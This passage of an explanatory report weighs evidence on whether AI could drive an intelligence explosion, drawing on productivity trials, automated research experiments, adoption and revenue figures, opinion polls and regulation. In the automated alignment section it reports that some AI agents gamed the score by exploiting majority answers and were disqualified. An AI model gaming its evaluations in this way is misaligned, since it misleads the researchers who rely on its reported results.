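In other trials, coding assistants made programmers faster. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, wrote a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex and realistic task and found a speed-up of about 21%, but warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later years.

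In the largest trials, which measured ordinary work, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the data on 4,867 developers and estimated that those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers gained more. The companies designed and ran the trials, and two of the researchers who analysed the data worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

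This gain is consistent with METR's first trial. The company trials included less experienced developers and counted finished tasks, a number that can rise when people divide their work into smaller pieces. METR timed experts working on code they knew extremely well. Researchers at an AI laboratory are similarly skilled, but much of their code is new, so neither result applies directly to them.

Even if the 26% gain is real, it would do little to start an intelligence explosion. In Cotra's calculation about Anthropic, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' labour, and better methods account for half of AI progress. On those assumptions, 26% more work from every researcher would speed up discovery by 12% and overall progress by only 6%. Agents that carry out whole tasks probably help more than the assistants in these trials, which only suggested code, but they would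 have to add a very large amount of labour to speed up progress much.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work, to find out whether it could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

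Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. With AI, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is only suggestive.

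Models of that generation had beaten experts on written biology tests, so such tests may reveal little about how much a model helps in practice. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Unlike the developers in METR's study, the people using AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The trial is a reason not to assume that AI will speed up laboratory science as quickly as it improves on tests. But experienced biologists already have the manual skills that beginners lack, so they may benefit more, or in different ways.

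### Research problems with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. This resembles the future AI safety problem of people having to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Results are scored 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% correct, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

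Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. Anthropic's researchers chose a problem that suits automation because it has one objective number to improve, and they also built the data sets and the scoring system. The two human participants co-wrote the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. If they worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours together, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked. Some agents cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had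 the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

The agents' best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and less well on programming (0.47). But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it brought no clear improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had adapted it poorly. For a feedback loop, this failure matters more than the score of 0.97, because a discovery can help build the next model only if it works in the models that laboratories make. Burtsev's measure of the loop depends on the share of contributions that are useful in this way.

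*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered more problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten known faults, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or making claims that a source does not support. People again selected the faults and tests in advance. For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

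For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after six hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. When scores are noisy, the highest of many tends to overstate how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

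The same study includes a small step towards AI building its successors. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, using only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the ten faults. The training changed how the model behaved but did not make it a better researcher, so it did not complete the loop that Good described.

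### Research problems without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks with no built-in score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent per question. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model meets data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers also wrote the questions, and they graded the results as they would a conference submission.

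The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had completed all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's own collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But they lacked judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

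Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change society slowly, helped run the study, though the team released the reviews so others could judge. A further run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures, so they are unlikely to come from a fault in one model or its software. Laboratories have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

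AI therefore seems to do research well when someone supplies a reliable way to score the results, and poorly when it has to decide what would count as an answer. How much this limits an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research can be scored this way, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Work on making a training program faster can be, but OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

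AI might learn to provide the missing judgement. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, so developers might be able to train AI to do better research by rewarding work that such reviewers approve. This would require reviewers that can recognise good research, and an experiment with two bad papers can't show whether these reviewers can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when results are hard to check, AI research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

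### From single tasks to a singularity

A randomised trial can show that AI caused a gain on a particular task. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it. They don't isolate what each new model adds, which matters because an acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI contributes enough to the next. Suppose last year's model made people twice as fast as they were without AI, and this year's makes them 2.1 times as fast. A trial of the new model would find that AI had more than doubled their speed, although they were only 5% faster than with last year's model.

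Trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended. At the rates METR measured, the software tasks that AI could complete would have become two to four times longer in that time. A null result with older models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of current ones.

Most trials change one person's tools and leave the organisation as it was. A similar trial of electric motors would have missed their main benefit, which came when owners rebuilt their factories. Trials can also miss bottlenecks. If only some developers in a company have AI, their colleagues may be able to review the extra code, but keeping up with reviews gets harder once every developer has AI. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the load on each reviewer doubled.

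A trial that assigns AI at random also can't measure how readily people would choose it. METR found some evidence of this by accident when developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. That suggests strong demand, but people can want a tool that doesn't make them faster. In METR's first trial, most developers kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down, and some said working with AI took less effort.

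## Observed use of AI and its effect on productivity

The chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, four years after its release, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is roughly one in seven people worldwide. However, national statistics show at most a modest gain in productivity, because most people use AI for a small part of their work and much of the time it saves never turns into finished products.

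### Users, firms and workers

The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected OpenAI's announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion a year later. It gained 550 million users in one year and 400 million in the next, although the last 200 million came within about two months. OpenAI counts the users itself, and it counts a person who asks one question a week the same as one who works with ChatGPT all day. More than 100 million users now pay, or about one in twelve, up from about one in fifteen in February.

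Use by firms looks much lower. The Census Bureau regularly asks US businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used AI only to write emails or keep its accounts might have answered no. The new question covers "any business function". The change almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption. Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% at the start of 2026 to just over 21% in the second quarter.

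These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, shows that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers.

Surveys of workers show even higher use, partly because people can use AI at work before their employer decides to adopt it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey working-age Americans every quarter about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.

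The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* concludes that generative AI is spreading as rapidly as personal computers did in the 1980s. The internet was much slower to reach the world's population, with only about 1% of people online in 1995, four years after the web opened to the public. Chatbots had the advantage of reaching people who were already online.

Even this pace is well below what explosive growth would require from adoption alone. In the earlier example, where AI makes workers five times as productive, adoption had to rise by almost 18 percentage points a year. Weekly use at work has risen by about six points a year, and nobody has shown that typical users are close to five times as productive.

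### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence of demand than user numbers, since a free product attracts many people who would never pay for it. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

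About half of that came in the third quarter, when revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so customers' use of its models grew faster than their spending.

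OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the $10 billion third-quarter figure to an unnamed person and reported that OpenAI declined to comment. Mediasat later attributed the figure to the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar. OpenAI's annual revenue rate at the end of September is unconfirmed. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* puts it at about $50 billion but mentions another report of $70 billion.

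The lower estimate fits the quarterly figure better. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year. If revenue grows by half every quarter, the annual rate at the end of a quarter is about a fifth higher than that quarter's average, or roughly $49 billion. Sales would have had to rise extremely fast in September alone to reach $70 billion.

The two companies count revenue differently, so their combined revenue of about $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year, is only a rough total. The annual figure would equal 0.35% of US output, although some of the customers are abroad. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so not all of the money comes from a mass market. OpenAI reportedly lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even on an adjusted measure, so investors still fund much of its growth.

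### How deeply people use it

Depth of adoption, meaning how much of the work AI does, is more informative than the number of users, because someone who uses a chatbot to improve one email a week counts as a user but hardly affects the firm's productivity. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, and that it saved them 2.2% of all working hours. For the people who used it, the saving is about 5.6% of their working time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

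The share of hours involving generative AI has grown more slowly than the publicity about it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that this share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025 (1.6 points), then by only 0.6 points in roughly the following year. Only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day. Survey estimates are noisy, and two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Workers may also misjudge the time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

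Firms that adopt AI seldom use it throughout the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. The OECD's chief economist has described a "large gap between exposure and actual use", where exposure means work that AI could affect. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of large firms were scaling up AI agents, but only 37% of respondents reported any effect on profit. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers gain but profits may not change.

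### From more code to more software

AI use is deepest in programming, so it is a good place to follow a gain from a single task to a finished product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months. The officer chose to measure output by the number of merged pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers add to a project after a colleague approves them.

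The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among people whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started. It then grew with practice, to about 1.5 times its old level under the strictest comparison, and doubled only after about nine months of use. This delay is a reason not to rely on short trials to estimate the eventual effect.

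When a company rewards people for a number, they may find ways to raise it without doing more. The developers' packages of work became larger, which suggests they were not splitting their work to raise the count. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, though some software faults take a long time to appear.

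The gain was largest in projects that began after 2021 and almost absent in older ones. Electric motors similarly helped most in new factories. The pattern also fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experts on large, long-established projects. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged staff to experiment, so other firms should probably expect smaller gains.

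Pull requests are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the versions they release to users. The economists compared each developer who took up AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers using autocomplete, those using agents that work alongside a programmer, and those using agents that work alone.

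| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Newer tools helped more. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete alone, by 20% with the first kind of agent added, and by 30% with all three tools. Commits rose by 180% with all three, but releases rose much less because people still had to review the code, combine it and decide what was ready for users.

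Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra checking. Suppose that code and checking start out equally important and that people do the same amount of checking as before. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the output from unlimited code goes through a second stage of the same kind, such as deciding what to release, the gain falls to 10%, and after a third it is less than 5%.

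A firm can reduce the loss by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, or by having AI do more of the reviewing, though the example assumes it does neither. This kind of bottleneck is therefore not permanent, but better code generation alone will not remove it.

Releasing more apps also does not guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, with smaller changes in two other marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may take time to find them. People also want to open only so many apps in a day. The economists had no comparable data on software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

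The effect on the whole economy is smaller still, because software is only one industry. If an industry made up 3% of the economy and AI raised its useful output by 30%, total output would rise by about 0.9%. An economist would struggle to see that rise in national output, even though someone who experienced the seventeenfold increase in lines of code could reasonably feel that everything had changed.

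### Productivity and jobs in the national statistics

US output per hour worked rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The later period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so the average can't show how much of the faster growth came from AI.

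In the survey of workers, the share of hours that AI saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in just under two years. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, this increase would have contributed about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth, around a sixth of the recent rate. Some of that time surely went on longer breaks or checking AI's mistakes, so the true contribution could be lower. It could also be higher if AI improved the quality of the work.

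Statisticians would find a contribution this small hard to isolate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated second-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%, a change twice as large as the contribution itself. A single strong quarter, such as the third, at 3.6%, is therefore little evidence of an AI boom.

Comparing industries avoids part of this problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI use had recently seen faster productivity growth, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the difference. Industries that use many computers and employ many well-paid professionals may adopt AI early and also have faster productivity growth for other reasons. Still, one would expect this pattern if AI raised productivity, and its absence would be worrying for optimists.

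The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* examined what executives told investors in their companies' quarterly calls. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned both AI and productivity referred to gains still to come.

Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment. The St. Louis Fed's business survey also suggests that firms have mostly used AI to produce more with the staff they have, and that most expect it to have little effect on staffing over the next year. Higher productivity does not have to reduce employment if firms can sell the extra output.

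Economists disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of people in their early twenties fell behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. Industry totals could easily hide this. If a firm hires five fewer graduates but keeps five experienced people who would otherwise have left, its total employment stays the same. Skeptics reply that companies usually cut recruitment first when borrowing becomes expensive or after a hiring boom, and that technology companies had reason to do so regardless of AI. Comparing young and older staff in the same firm rules out causes that affect both equally, but not a general tendency to spare experienced workers. The evidence is good enough to take the effect seriously, but the effect does not amount to mass unemployment.

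Workers' share of US output fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus looked for a rising capital share as one sign of a singularity, and Korinek and colleagues expect workers' share to fall steeply in their extreme scenario. But Nordhaus already saw capital's share rising before generative AI existed, so the new low is weak evidence of an approaching singularity.

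### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise economic growth before anyone finds a use for it, because national accounts include new buildings and equipment in output. A data centre counts during construction, even if it later stands idle. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and its infrastructure. That equals about 3% of a year's US output, although Anthropic will spread the spending over many years.

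Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and companies increase their spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion. If they import half of the additional equipment, domestic output rises by $150 billion, which adds 0.5 percentage points to growth. Spending $700 billion again the following year would add nothing to growth, because growth depends on the change in spending. Cutting spending back to $400 billion would reduce growth. An investment boom can therefore raise growth for a few years and then lower it, whether or not the technology works.

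Such a boom also makes workers look more productive, because it raises output with few extra hours of work. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, by the investment firm GSFM, gives this as one reason why US output per hour grew by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. It does not measure how much of the growth came from AI investment, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

Total factor productivity is a better test than output per hour of whether people are using AI well, because it excludes gains that come simply from having more equipment. The St. Louis Fed reports that it grew by only 0.07% in the US in the year to the first quarter of 2026, based on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that also adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. Fast growth in output per hour is therefore not yet good evidence of a broad technological gain. AI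 could still be useful, since the productivity J-curve predicts weak figures while firms are redesigning their work.

### What explosive growth would look like

Growth of 30% a year would mean about 6.8% every quarter. US business output grew by about 0.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or 3.7% at an annual rate. The difference would be obvious without subtle statistics, and later revisions to the data would not matter much. It would also be visible quickly, because the government publishes its first estimate of productivity about five weeks after a quarter ends.

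The important delay would come earlier, while the fast-growing part of the economy was still small. Suppose one sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows 2% a year.

| Year | Sector's share of output at the end of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 37.7% |

Total growth would look ordinary in the first year. By the third year it would be unusual, but economists could still mistake it for an investment boom. It would not pass 30% until the seventh year, and by then the sector would be more than half of the economy.

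The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic have grown more than fivefold in a year, which looks a little like the start of such a process. But much of that revenue is a cost to other firms, and it adds to national output only to the extent that those firms produce something more valuable with what they buy. Hanson also warned that small, fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down, and Anthropic's growth has begun to slow.

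The survey of working hours could give an earlier sign of rapid growth than national output. If saved time were the only source of growth, 30% growth in one year would require AI to save a further 23% of the hours people now work, and people to use all of that time productively. The share of hours saved has recently risen by about a third of a percentage point a year.

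## Public opinion, law and supply as limits on adoption

For AI to cause explosive growth, people would have to use it for far more of their work than they do now. They might refuse, their governments might forbid it, or electricity and chips might run short. Polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but its use keeps rising. Opposition has worked much better against technologies that need a permit and a building site.

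### What the polls found

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, only 37% were more concerned than excited.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who said "too fast" was almost the same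 in both polls, even though hardly anyone was unsure in the second, so it doesn't seem to depend much on which answers were offered.

Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 US adults, reports that Americans want AI to slow down but also want the US to develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too. When a poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

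Public opinion of AI has fluctuated rather than steadily worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

Attitudes to AI vary so much between countries that opposition in one is a poor guide to what others will accept. Americans are among the most worried of those surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports on a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025, alongside separate US surveys. Across countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned about AI, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, an average of 50% said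 that products using AI made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts the British figure at 62%, with only 29% excited.

### Why people use what they distrust

Pew's yearly surveys show how little the growth in use has depended on people feeling better about AI.

| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
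| Use or have used ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last increase is less certain than the others. Young adults use AI more than older people do, yet the share of them who are mainly concerned about it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Quinnipiac University also found low trust alongside growing use. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust* reports that in the university's March 2026 poll, 76% trusted AI rarely or only sometimes, but the share who had never used it had fallen from 33% to 27% in about a year.

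One reason is that people can check what a chatbot produces. Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes to write without a chatbot, while getting a draft from one and reading it takes five. If half the drafts are so poor that the writer has to start again without it, the average letter takes 20 minutes, so even this unreliable tool saves a third of the time. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 21% of people in New Zealand trust AI's output enough not to double-check it.

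Another reason people use AI despite their concerns is that the user gets the benefit while the feared harm falls on society. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it, but 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% good. A worker who gives up chatbots loses the help without saving anyone's job. People also use AI without looking for it. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and an employer can make AI part of a job.

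Distrust may still limit how deeply people use AI. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used it but only 23% used it regularly. Someone who checks every answer can still save time by using AI to write letters, but can't hand a whole department's work over to it.

Distrust also matters more when someone else decides to use AI on people. In the New Zealand results, 64% were comfortable with AI improving their search results, but only 34% were comfortable with AI screening job applicants. Rejected applicants have good reason to want a law because they can't check the system's work or choose another system. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Public distrust is therefore more likely to slow AI through regulation than through a boycott.

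### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis, unlike chatbots, had to wait for permission. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public streets in Austin. The project became Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until a state regulator approved this in August 2023. That October, a car from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a year later.

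Waymo then grew quickly. The figures below come from *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026), *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) and *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs).

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | More than 100,000 |
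| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| Early 2026 | 500,000 |

Waymo's rides rose fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in roughly the next eleven. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*). By September, the company operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo can sometimes start paid rides within months of mapping a city, but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Repealing rules would not necessarily help in those places, because the company is waiting for rules to be written.

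Besides needing permission, Waymo was limited by the size of its fleet. It had just over 3,000 cars at the end of 2025, so 500,000 rides a week meant about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 6,000 cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, its busiest month there, but that its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, earning nothing.

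Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company from the state's freeways. The decision also affected passengers in other states. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped paid freeway rides in all its markets, including Arizona, Florida and Texas, while continuing tests with trained staff at the wheel.

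The department acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, with similar incidents as early as May. A regulator would have been right to object to this driving fault however much the public liked the taxis. The case is good evidence that one kind of mistake in a dangerous setting can delay a whole service, but it can't show how long society would delay a nearly faultless system.

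### How opponents stopped nuclear plants

Opponents of nuclear power sometimes stopped plants that had already been built. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its citizens voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on, and it has never operated. In the US, the Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant near New York City. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal rules required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in planning. In 1989 the company agreed to give up the plant, which had run only at low power for tests.

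Refusal worked because a power station needs a fixed site and official approval before it can sell anything. Opponents had to win only one decision, and delay helped them even when they lost. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest, each year of delay adds $500 million in interest. Most voters also lost little by refusing, because electricity from coal or gas worked just as well in their homes.

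Public opposition was only part of the reason nuclear power stalled. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. France, meanwhile, built dozens of reactors and came to get most of its electricity from them. Austria's refusal kept nuclear power out of Austria but did not stop other countries from building or improving reactors.

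A chatbot has few of these weaknesses, since a user needs only a phone and an internet connection. The data centre that runs it is more exposed because it needs land, a large power connection and usually the consent of local officials. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs and water use. Data centres became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

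A company that can't build a data center in one town can try another town or another country, and most users will never notice where the chips are. Local opposition is therefore more likely to make AI expensive than to stop it, unless so many places refuse that companies run out of good sites.

### Laws and pauses in 2026

The European Union's AI Act mainly restricts how companies sell and use AI. It has taken effect in stages since February 2025, when it banned uses such as social scoring. The strictest remaining duties cover "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit decisions. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties could slow adoption in banks and personnel departments, but they would hardly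 affect an automated researcher inside an American laboratory.

US states have begun to regulate AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they can develop AI. Some members of Congress have tried to prevent such laws. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 and that a Republican congressman then proposed a temporary one.

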